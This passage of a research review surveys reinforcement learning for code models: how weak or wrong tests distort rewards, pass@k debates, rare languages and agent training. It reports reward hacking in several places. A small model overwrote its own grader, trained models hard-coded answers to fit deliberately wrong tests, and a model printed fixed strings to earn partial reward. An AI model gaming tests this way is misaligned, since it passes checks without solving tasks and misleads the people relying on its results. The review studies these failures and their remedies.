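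Test quality also matters when tests are used to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own solutions. Training on solutions that passed HardTests lowered the model's score with one attempt from 38.48% to 36.00%, and training on solutions that failed lowered it to 34.00%. With ten attempts, training on the passing solutions raised the score to 60.00%, while training on the failing ones lowered it to 54.92%.

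In a fourth experiment, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, on about 3,300 competition problems (*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*). The table compares all four experiments.

| Experiment | Model size | Training tasks | Result with weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1.5 billion | Short Python tasks | 0.20 points lower than with stronger tests |
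| He and colleagues | 4 billion | Competition problems | 2.5 points lower with one attempt |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | 7 or 14 billion | Competition problems | Sudden drop, shown only in a graph |
| Zhang, Yan and colleagues | 32 billion | Competition problems | 2.4 points lower with one attempt |

The larger models also had harder tasks, so these results don't show whether model size or task difficulty explains the pattern. Size could matter because a larger model may learn more from a faulty reward.

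Longer training is a less convincing explanation. He et al. found a difference within 100 steps, whereas Zhang found no increase in false positives over 800 steps. The step counts are not directly comparable, though, because the experiments used different numbers of tasks and attempts per step.

The difficulty of the tasks seems more important, because it affects the kind of mistake that passes the tests. Brute force can pass small tests on hundreds of competition problems, so a model rewarded for it may use it on new ones, where it fails tests with large inputs. Rewarding a solution that misreads a convention in one MBPP task has little effect on how the model solves other tasks.

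The models in Zhang's experiment may also have learned too little for faulty rewards to matter much. Code training improved the 7B *AceReason-Nemotron* model by 7.4 points on LiveCodeBench, while Zhang's models improved by fewer than three points on either benchmark. Repeating Zhang's comparison on competition problems with models of several sizes would show which of these differences matters.

### Following a wrong test

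The wrong programs in Zhang's audit looked like ordinary attempts. In test gaming, by contrast, the program passes the tests by some means other than solving the task. For example, the program may return stored answers for particular inputs, or the model may change the tests. Such code is hallucinated if the model presents it as a working solution.

A model with access to its own evaluator can quickly learn to game it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of the experiment, 99.9% of its attempts exploited this, and it solved only 1.2% of the tasks. The result depends on that access, which a secure training system would not allow.

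A model can also be misled without any such access. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, tested what models do when the feedback itself is wrong. Their training method resembles RLEF, in which a model reads test results and tries again, but it is cheaper because it reuses recorded conversations:

1. A reference model writes up to three programs for each problem and reads a failing test result after each one.
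2. The researchers cut these conversations after each result.
3. GRPO trains the model to write only the next program, with a reward equal to the share of hidden tests that it passes.

This training raised scores on ordinary problems in LiveCodeBench from 22.7% to 31.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 32.3% to 37.9% for Qwen3-8B. These gains include the effect of an initial stage of reinforcement learning on single programs.

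For the gaming test, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and the tests expect 5 for the inputs 2 and 3, and 20 for 10 and 10. After the swap, a program that adds correctly fails both tests. The model should keep that program, but a model that follows the feedback will change it until 2 and 3 give 20.

GPT-5 sorted the resulting errors into types, and its labels agreed with the researchers' in 47 of 50 cases. Some programs contained the wrong answer for a particular input. Others had general logic altered to fit the wrong test, and still others solved a different problem from the one in the description.

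| Model | Stored answers | Logic fitted to the wrong test | Different problem | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B, untrained | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 61 |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained | 40 | 70 | 82 | 4 | 196 |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained with wrong feedback added | 23 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 119 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 73 | 67 | 89 | 0 | 229 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 435 | 171 | 249 | 0 | 855 |
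| Qwen3-8B, trained with wrong feedback added | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 85 |

Ordinary training roughly tripled the number of cases for R1-Distill and nearly quadrupled it for Qwen3. In Qwen3, stored answers rose from about a third of the cases to half. Because these are counts rather than rates, they rise partly because a better model writes more correct programs that wrong feedback can spoil. This effect explains only a small part of the increase, since Qwen3's success rate on a related set of unaltered problems rose from 47.4% to just 56.9%.

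The researchers had not swapped any outputs in the ordinary training data, so the reward did not directly encourage this behaviour. Following the feedback was usually the best way to earn the reward in that data, and the models seem to have learned to follow it even when it contradicted the problem description. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are larger models from 2025, also solved fewer of the altered problems after reading the feedback, although the experiment does not show why.

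*COBALT* also tested a remedy, adding between 6,000 and 7,000 examples in which the model read a false test result. The hidden tests still determined the reward, so a model that followed the false result usually lost reward. For Qwen3, the number of cases fell from 855 to 85, well below the 229 before any training. For R1-Distill, it fell from 196 to 119, still almost twice its number before any training.

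With the remedy, the share of altered problems that Qwen3 solved rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the conversation, whereas without it the share had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. Performance on LiveCodeBench dropped slightly, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming more cautious about feedback in general. Most of the remaining cases in Qwen3 were programs that solved a different problem, which are harder to spot than stored answers.

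Models in this test could change only their own programs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also alters tests, but *COBALT* explains that it studies whether models get around the tests by modifying them or the evaluation scripts. Zhang notes that another benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, 2025), found that language models are good at detecting clear cases of gaming. Both benchmarks evaluate models that have already been trained, so they can't show whether rewarding models for passing tests caused the gaming.

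### Repairing the tests

The most direct fix is to add tests that catch more mistakes. HardTests (He et al.) uses GPT-4o to produce the test inputs. GPT-4o writes small inputs directly and writes programs that generate large random ones. For problems with only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, it writes a separate input generator for each answer. It also describes plausible wrong solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. Up to eight correct programs written by humans then produce the expected outputs, and the system keeps only outputs on which such programs agree.

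Most of the improvement in precision came from the generators. On the hardest problems, precision for the 7B model's programs was 8% with only the directly written inputs, 48% with the random and answer-specific generators, and 56% with all of them. Generating the tests for one problem cost about 23 US cents. However, the method needs correct solutions, which about a third of the problems the researchers had collected lacked.

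Varied inputs should also run more of a program's branches, and any call to an invented function in those branches would crash. Stronger tests might therefore reduce hallucinated code as well as wrong solutions, but He and colleagues did not measure this.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues collect almost correct programs, which pass some of the existing tests but not all, and ask a language model for inputs that make them fail. They then group tests that catch the same programs and keep a varied selection. With a pass-or-fail reward, Qwen3-32B scored 67.84% on LiveCodeBench after training on the new tests and 65.41% after training on the original ones.

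In the same study, the researchers recreated the HardTests method with about 40 tests per problem. The model trained on these tests scored 65.25%, no better than the 65.75% it reached when trained on tests that a language model had written directly. Limiting the number of tests may have weakened the method. The comparison omits the untrained model's score, so it doesn't show how much training helped.

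Generated tests introduce new errors because some are invalid and can reject correct programs. The researchers' automatic check rejected about 30% of the generated tests as invalid, but manual inspection showed that about 10% of those it accepted were invalid too. If the remaining invalid tests were spread evenly, only about 1.5% of suites with 40 tests would have none. Training still worked, so the invalid tests were probably concentrated in certain problems, or correct programs often passed them anyway.

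False negatives, where tests reject correct programs, can also hold back training. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes a run with added problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution. The model stopped improving early, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to avoid correct algorithms. On tasks that a model rarely solves, rejecting one of its few correct programs may leave the whole group of attempts without a reward.

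Zhang, Yan and colleagues reduce this effect with partial credit. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction of tests it passes. Partial credit raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.84% to 68.39%, and from 66.02% to 67.21% when they left out the check for invalid tests. Both gains are small but consistent with partial credit reducing the harm from faulty tests.

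Giving little partial credit protects complete solutions from the problem *Beyond Binary* found, in which easy tests dominate the reward. It does not help in groups without a complete solution, because GRPO scales small differences in reward back up.

Another approach is to improve the test writer together with the coder. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a model learns by self-play to write both code and tests. Unlike a fixed suite, the tests can become harder as the programs improve. But a model may make the same mistake in both roles. If it misreads a task, its tests will accept programs based on the same misreading, and the reward will reinforce the error.

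Using a different model to write the tests may not remove this risk. Zhang found that the three small models, from different developers, tended to have false positives on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between models. Some of their wrong outputs were identical. Tests written by language models can also be too strict. In the SWE-bench audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close the gaps were defective and rejected the official repair.

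A language model can also read accepted programs and look for mistakes that the tests missed. Zhang tested this on programs from the two small models used in the repeat experiments. Given one correct and one wrong program at random, GPT-5.6 rated the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged its own programs, the figure fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, was no better at judging DeepSeek's programs, so the drop seems to come from the programs being harder to judge, not from the model reviewing its own work. A reviewer may therefore help least with the errors of the strongest coding models.

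Developers can find out before training which tasks' tests most need repair. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them on both suites, which flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. During training with the weak suite, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Eighteen tasks produced about half of the false positives. Some of those 18 had faulty additional tests rather than weak original ones, so a developer would have to check both suites before changing either.

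## Experiments on problems the model could not solve before training

If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO makes no update from that problem, even if the tests are flawless. Researchers disagree about whether training can give a model a skill it lacked or only makes existing skills more reliable. A separate question is whether a newly learned skill still works when the problem changes. Both questions matter for rare programming tasks, because models seldom solve them and they seldom look exactly like the training examples.

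### The case that training adds nothing new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, with k rising into the hundreds. They counted a problem as within a model's ability if any of its k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as k grew. A model that had learned new skills should solve more problems than its starting version even at large k.

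Their code experiments used two pairs of models:

| Trained model | Starting model | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems from LeetCode and TACO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | LiveCodeBench (279 problems), HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| DeepCoder-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench |

The largest k in the paper's experiments is typically 128, 256 or 1,024. The paper plots the code results as curves, which follow the same pattern as those for maths. The gap in maths could be large. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before training than after it at k = 128.

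The paper also lists which of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems each 7B model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which both solved. After training, the model solved one new problem and no longer solved four others, a difference small enough to be chance.

In maths, longer training made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt (pass@1) but less likely to solve it within 256 attempts (pass@256). Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, and its pass@1 on test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450. Its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%.

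They also found that the trained model's solutions were ones the starting model was already likely to write, though they checked this on only two maths problems. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the maths scores at every k. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites another sceptical result, which found that sampling from a sharpened version of the starting model's own distribution, where likely answers become likelier, can match or beat reinforcement learning.

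### How solid the crossovers are

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. All the points on a curve come from the same set of attempts, so the results at different values of k are not independent evidence that one model trails the other. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore tested whole curves at once and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at a larger one.

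Yang used 1,000 problems to retest four of the maths models that the sceptical case is based on. All four pairs of curves crossed, after 25 to 74 attempts. Only one crossover met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The limit on answer length can also change which model does better. Yang ran two other trained models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the 542 problems of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With up to 8,000 tokens per answer, both beat their starting model at one attempt and were never reliably behind it. With 2,000 tokens, both were behind at every k up to 64, because the limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers but only 50% of the starting model's. An effect this severe is unlikely in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, who allowed at least 16,000 tokens, though Yang did not retest their code models.

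However, some crossovers were real. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new maths problems, two 1.5B models fell behind their starting model between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7B models showed no reliable loss up to 128 attempts. In a controlled experiment, Yang trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

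Training helped with hard problems on average, and the losses came from a few problems. The starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. The trained models failed every attempt at about 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting models could solve, because they had settled on one wrong answer to each. A code model could similarly settle on one plausible but nonexistent method name, and extra attempts would not correct it.

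### Whether a rare success counts as ability

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so pass@256 barely distinguishes it from a model that succeeds every time. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@256 does not measure practical usefulness, and use it to find the limits of what a model can do. They argue that a few hundred attempts is realistic and that a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

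The argument about luck holds only for good tests. If a suite accepts one wrong program in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 256 wrong programs passes is 23%, assuming errors are independent. Weak tests can therefore make a model appear to solve problems it can't, and the effect grows with k. This probably favours the starting model, because its wrong programs tend to be more varied.

For hallucinated code, the result of a single attempt matters more than pass@256. Suppose a model writes the right method name in 1% of its programs and an invented one in the rest. If training raises the rate to 80%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to 100%, but the share of programs with an invented name falls from 99% to 20%. A programmer who asks once would benefit greatly, even if the sceptics are right that the model learned nothing new.

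A model that fails a fixed number of attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 1,024 maths problems through a few steps of training. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from no correct attempts to at least one, while 116 went from at least one to none. Much of this change is probably due to chance, so a model that first solves a problem during training may have been able to solve it before.

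### Learning a puzzle language from nothing

A stronger test uses problems that the starting model practically never solves. Sun and colleagues built such problems into DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles generated from templates. One group is based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which the player's program accepts or rejects robots based on the coloured tape they carry. The program's main instructions either remove the colour at the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour at the end. The researchers invented a text syntax for these programs, so no model could have seen it in pretraining, and each prompt explains it in full.

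In the puzzle family called HAS, a program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward alone stalled, so the researchers tried partial credit in two ways:

- With partial credit throughout, the score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
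- With partial credit as a warm-up and the pass-or-fail reward afterwards, the share of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then shot up to nearly 100%.

The fully trained model also solved the test puzzles. For example, before training, the model's program for finding the sequence blue, red, red, red rejected any tape that began with red, so it missed the sequence when it appeared later on the tape. The program also left out the instruction types that the syntax requires, even though the prompt listed them. After training, the model wrote valid instructions, and when a partial match failed, its program returned to the right earlier state and kept searching.

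The model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average chance of success could still have been as high as about one in 4,000. Each training step used 768 attempts, so at that rate about one step in six would have contained a correct program, too few for the pass-or-fail run to start improving. The warm-up made complete solutions common enough for the model to learn from the stricter reward. Used this way, partial credit avoids part of the problem that *Beyond Binary* found, because it no longer determines the reward once complete solutions appear.

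Sun and colleagues saw the sudden jump again with the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron on HAS, and with Qwen3-4B on puzzles called REGEX, in which the tape must match a pattern exactly. When they continued training on REGEX after the jump, the model's performance collapsed.

### Other ways to get started

Easier puzzles can replace partial credit if they are of the right kind. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. After practice on REGEX, which like HAS involves recognizing patterns in the tape, the model went on to master HAS. After practice on COMPR, where the program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, the model made little progress on HAS. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also describes skills from easier problems carrying over to problems the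 starting model could not solve.

Reusing successful programs from earlier attempts made the jump on HAS happen earlier but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model its failed tests also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable.

In one family of problems, PREPEND, the program must put colours at the front of the tape using instructions that can add them only at the end. With partial credit, the fraction of tests passed rose slightly, but no program passed them all.

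Zhu and colleagues tried to train on groups of attempts that had all failed. In their maths experiments, the model was more uncertain about the opening tokens of failed attempts at problems it later solved than of attempts at problems it never solved. Their method ranks the failed attempts in each group by this uncertainty and penalizes the most uncertain ones most, because the model still has alternatives there. It raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on one 30-problem competition and 6.6 points on another, or about three more problems solved on the first and two on the second.

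The disagreement between sceptics and optimists may come partly from the problems they chose. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic maths problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, but it did on longer ones when the problems used for reinforcement learning had 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally. When those problems were much too hard, the gains disappeared.

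This fits both sides' results. Standard coding benchmarks resemble problems that pretraining has already covered, so further training adds little at large k. HAS was too hard at first, but the warm-up enabled the model to succeed occasionally.

### How the skills transfer to altered problems

To study transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, in which the model writes a Python program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Qwen3-4B could already solve some of the basic versions, so these results do not show a model learning a skill from scratch. The reported tests for HAS covered only new puzzles of the same kind.

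The researchers trained the model on 6,000 basic problems in six groups, each with one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls. The reward was pass-or-fail throughout. After 300 training steps, they tested the model on three kinds of altered problem.

| Test problems | Programs that passed every test after training |
|---|---|
| As difficult as in training | 70–85% |
| Harder, first level | 50–75% |
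| Harder, second level | 15–50% |
| Harder, third level | Below 10% |
| Two familiar complications combined | 60–70% |
| A different approach needed | Near 0% |

Harder versions had tighter containers, polygons with more sides and faster balls. The model had rarely solved any of them before training and solved more of them afterwards, so it had learned more than the training examples. The gain shrank quickly as the problems became harder.

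The model did surprisingly well on problems that combined complications it had practised separately. For instance, after practising with rotating containers and with moving containers, it could handle one that did both. Its success rate on combinations had been near zero before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine because each complication can be a separate piece of code.

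The problems meant to need a different approach used special starting positions, from which a ball bounces in a perfectly regular cycle. The physics is the same, so an exact simulation would have solved these problems too. The researchers attributed the failure to an inability to find a new kind of solution, but the learned programs may just have been too inaccurate.

### A good strategy that the model abandons

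A model can also lose a strategy it had learned. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the source code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. The model had to read code rather than write it. The functions transformed strings of digits, and in the main experiment several inputs could give the same output.

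Suppose a function drops the last digit and replaces the first with the sum of the two, modulo 5. A model can work backwards from an output by choosing any last digit and calculating what the first must be. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess complete inputs and check them one by one.

After training with outputs of four to six digits and two answers per task, the model solved over 90% of tasks of the same kind, including some with new functions. It used derivation in 85% of them. The researchers then tested four variations. When tasks required three to six answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. The model's use of derivation fell below 50% in the other three: longer outputs, longer outputs with more answers, and functions that change the string's length. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most failures, the model tried one guess after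 another until it ran out of tokens.

To fix this, the researchers replaced half of the training tasks with tasks that have a single answer. For example, a function might reverse the digits and add 1 to each. These tasks are less like the altered tests, which ask for several answers, and are no harder by the researchers' measures. But guessing seldom succeeds when only one input in 10,000 or more is correct, so the reward favours derivation more strongly. With the mixed training, the model used derivation on 91% of tasks with length-changing functions, up from 48%. Its accuracy rose considerably on altered tasks and hardly changed on ordinary ones.

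When the remedy was increased to three single-answer tasks for every task with several answers, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with equal numbers of each. It chose the right method but made errors in carrying it out, perhaps because it had less practice at finding several answers. The main results come from one model. Llama-3.1-8B learned the basic task too poorly for a comparison, and Qwen3-4B had almost mastered it after 20 steps.

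Something similar could happen with APIs. A model might earn its reward by guessing method names from common conventions or by checking them in the documentation it has been given. Both strategies pass the tests when the training libraries follow the conventions, so the difference would appear only with an unusual library. Pang and Wang's result suggests adding training tasks where guessing fails, such as tasks that use libraries with arbitrary method names and full documentation.

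### What the puzzles leave out

DELTA's puzzles are easier to learn from than many rare programming tasks. The prompt explains the whole language, so the model never has to guess a name, as it would with a small, undocumented library. Partial credit also suits the puzzles, because a half-right program sorts some tapes correctly. But a program that calls a nonexistent function on every path crashes in every test and scores zero however good the rest is, so a warm-up on partial credit gives the model no signal.

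The model also had an unusual amount of practice, making nearly 350,000 attempts at versions of one kind of puzzle in the 450 steps before the jump. Sun and colleagues warn that, in a large mixed training set, a model attempts any single hard problem too rarely to learn it this way. A rare task in a real project also has no template that can produce hundreds of variants.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether models could apply maths skills learned in one setting, such as problems about zoos, to another, such as problems about schools. Reinforcement learning enabled this if simple examples from the new setting had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they had made up 0.1% or less. The threshold may be lower for larger models, but no small code library makes up close to 1% of a real model's training data.

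Training on real code has also produced uneven gains. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted 156 hardware design problems by how often a model solved them before reinforcement learning. Problems with a pass rate below 20% improved the most, although problems chosen for a low first score tend to score higher when measured again, even without training. Ten problems had a pass rate of zero both before and after training.

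In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on requests to change real software projects. The model earned a reward only if every hidden test passed. The researchers' own company, Surge AI, supplied the tasks. In the table, a harness is the software through which the model reads files and runs commands.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
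|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |
| Held-out projects, same reasoning effort as in training | 31.1% | 39.7% | +8.6 (6.4 to 10.8) |
| Held-out projects, full reasoning effort | 35.4% | 37.8% | +2.4 (−0.2 to 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, training harness | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, another harness | 65.8% | 67.4% | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |

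The model improved on projects it had never trained on, but its gains there and on Terminal-Bench shrank when the reasoning effort or the harness differed from training. The scores also don't establish whether the model solved any problems it could not solve before training, because SWE-bench Pro V2, for instance, allowed only two attempts per task.

These studies measured how many problems models solved and did not count invented names. Invented instructions would be easy to count in DELTA, because its puzzle language has only a few valid instruction types and a parser can flag any others. Researchers could track invalid instructions through the warm-up and the long plateau to see whether a model stops producing them well before it solves its first puzzle.

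## Experiments on rare languages and unfamiliar codebases

DELTA's prompts described its whole puzzle language, but with a rarely used programming language, the model has to rely on what little it saw in pretraining. The Stack v2, for example, contains about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes of Julia and Fortran. Developers can still reuse problems and tests written for common languages. A program that reads two numbers and prints their sum, for instance, has the same correct output in Fortran as in Python.

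### One set of tests for every language

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used this property to train models in five programming languages. Ordinary unit tests call a Python function with Python values, so someone has to translate them for each new language. The researchers had a language model rewrite such tasks so that the program reads and prints text. The same checker then works for every language, because it only compares the printed text with the expected output. To add a language, a developer writes a short file with instructions for installing it and running its programs.

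The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each language. They used GRPO on 5,369 competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem and a pass-or-fail reward. The table gives the percentage of 499 LiveCodeBench problems that each model solved in one attempt, before and after training in the language tested.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11 to 23 | 10 to 22 | 10 to 15 | 1 to 7 | 0 to 15 |
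| Qwen3-8B | 11 to 25 | 9 to 25 | 9 to 19 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 8 to 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Phi-4-mini | 8 to 12 | 8 to 8 | 5 to 12 | not reported | not reported |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 6 | not reported | not reported |

The models could not run code or read error messages in this test, so the gains come from changes in their weights. A translated version of HumanEval asks for functions instead of whole programs. On it, Qwen3-4B gained only 3 points in Lua and Julia, but 7 points in R, slightly more than on LiveCodeBench.

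The Fortran experiment shows that the method can work with very little initial success. Before this training, Qwen3-4B solved the training problems in 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, about one training step in nine would contain a correct program, and the first several steps contained none. Over the whole run, 6.64% of attempts succeeded.

Imitation worked less well. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 1,987 Fortran answers from Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score to 3% at most. But the paper describes no check that those answers were correct, and Sonnet 4 solved only 12% of the test problems, so many of the examples may have been wrong.

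### Which errors became rarer

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also examined the errors in OCaml programs that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training. They took five programs for each of 100 problems and had Claude Sonnet 4 label the bugs, allowing more than one label per program.

| Bug | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 55% | 35% |
| Misused function or missing library | 60% | 32% |
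| Faulty logic | 18% | 25% |

The second class includes calls to functions that do not exist, so this is one of the few measurements related to invented APIs taken before and after training with an execution-based reward. The class also includes forgotten imports and real functions called with the wrong parameters. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody checked the function names against the OCaml libraries. Faulty logic may have become more common partly because it is easier to recognize in a program without more basic errors.

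Some of the improvement may come from hints in the training prompts. For OCaml and Fortran, the researchers showed faulty programs to OpenAI's o3 and added its advice to every training prompt. The OCaml advice names real functions, such as `float_of_int` and `split_on_char`. The researchers left the advice out of the test prompts, so the model may have learned these names during training, when its prompts included them. The hints can't fully explain the improvement, because the paper reports the same pattern of errors for Lua and Julia, whose prompts specified only a version.

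The researchers also tried giving a reward of 0.2 to Lua programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. Invented functions normally cause a crash, so this reward should discourage them more than it discourages faulty logic. Instead, the model often wrote programs that printed a fixed string such as "0" without attempting the problem. It solved 13% to 16% of held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 25% under the pass-or-fail reward.

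### Whether training in one language helps another

The results for the Qwen models in *Agnostics* contradict the paper's claim that training in one language does not lower performance in others. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that two of the five models solved in each language.

| Training language | Qwen3-4B, Lua | Qwen3-4B, Julia | Qwen3-4B, R | DeepSeek-Coder, Lua | DeepSeek-Coder, Julia | DeepSeek-Coder, R |
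|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Lua | 23.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Julia | 8.4 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| R | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 9.8 |

Training either Qwen model in one of these languages always lowered its score in the other two. DeepSeek-Coder improved in every language, and training in Julia helped its Lua score more than training in Lua did. This may be because DeepSeek-Coder had no earlier reinforcement learning and still had general skills to learn, such as handling input and output.

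*Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on test results in Go, PHP or Ruby improved the model in that language, but training in any of ten other languages helped little on average and sometimes made it worse.

As a remedy, they first fine-tuned the Llama base model on solutions to 3,111 problems, each written in eight languages, then trained it by reinforcement learning on test rewards in C++ or Python alone. After training in C++, the gains carried over better to Go, PHP and Ruby, which the fine-tuning had not included. Fine-tuning on eight languages without matching solutions helped less. Matching programs may therefore teach a model to separate what a program does from how a language expresses it. This could help with algorithms, but it can't teach the model the names of a new language's library functions.

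### Hardware languages and proof languages

Verilog, a language for describing circuits, is also rare in training data, and developers can test Verilog code by simulation. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes a checker that feeds random inputs to the model's circuit and a reference circuit and compares their outputs. For circuits without memory, the checker uses 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs each.

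*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* tracked the errors of a model called K2-Think-SFT during GRPO training with simulation tests. The model answered without tools, as in the *Agnostics* evaluation.

| Outcome on 156 Verilog problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not parse | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Code parses but breaks another language rule | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Code compiles but fails simulation | 13.1% | 16.6% |
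| Code passes | 64.5% | 71.8% |

The first class includes ordinary slips, such as a missing `end`, as well as invented keywords, so it gives only an upper limit on invention. The study's conclusion that such training only teaches models to write code that compiles seems too strong, because the rise in passing programs equals about two thirds of the fall in the first two classes. The gains were uneven, however, with 46 problems moving to a better class and 34 to a worse one. For a related model that had already gone through general reinforcement learning, 19 problems improved and only 2 got worse.

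Training can use a proof checker instead of tests. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in Dafny, a language whose checker tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every input. The model's success rate also rose from 17.2% to 36.6% in Verus, a proof system for Rust, which the training did not include.

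Dafny rejects an undefined name even in a branch that no test would reach. The model could also consult the checker for up to 20 turns per task during the evaluation, so it may have learned to use a checker's messages well, not just to write better first drafts.

### Training agents on whole projects

Even when a large software project uses a common language, it contains unfamiliar names because it defines its own functions. An agent can look these up and run the code. In *OriGent*, Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to repair hardware projects and tested it on 417 tasks from six projects it had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of tasks solved from 40.8% to 66.8%, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward raised it to 74.2%. The leading models already solve over 90%.

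The agent also became far more persistent. It made an average of 31 tool calls per task before training, 159 after fine-tuning and 314 after GRPO. The untrained agent often stopped after one edit or a failed build. However, much of the extra effort was wasted. When the final agent failed a task, it wrote nearly 12 times as much text as the untrained agent did when it failed.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested transfer more broadly. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. Their company, Surge AI, had built the tasks. The reward on repository tasks had two parts:

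- The model earned the fraction of hidden checks for the requested change that it passed. Passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25.
- If the change broke any test of existing behaviour, the reward was 0, even if all 12 new checks passed.

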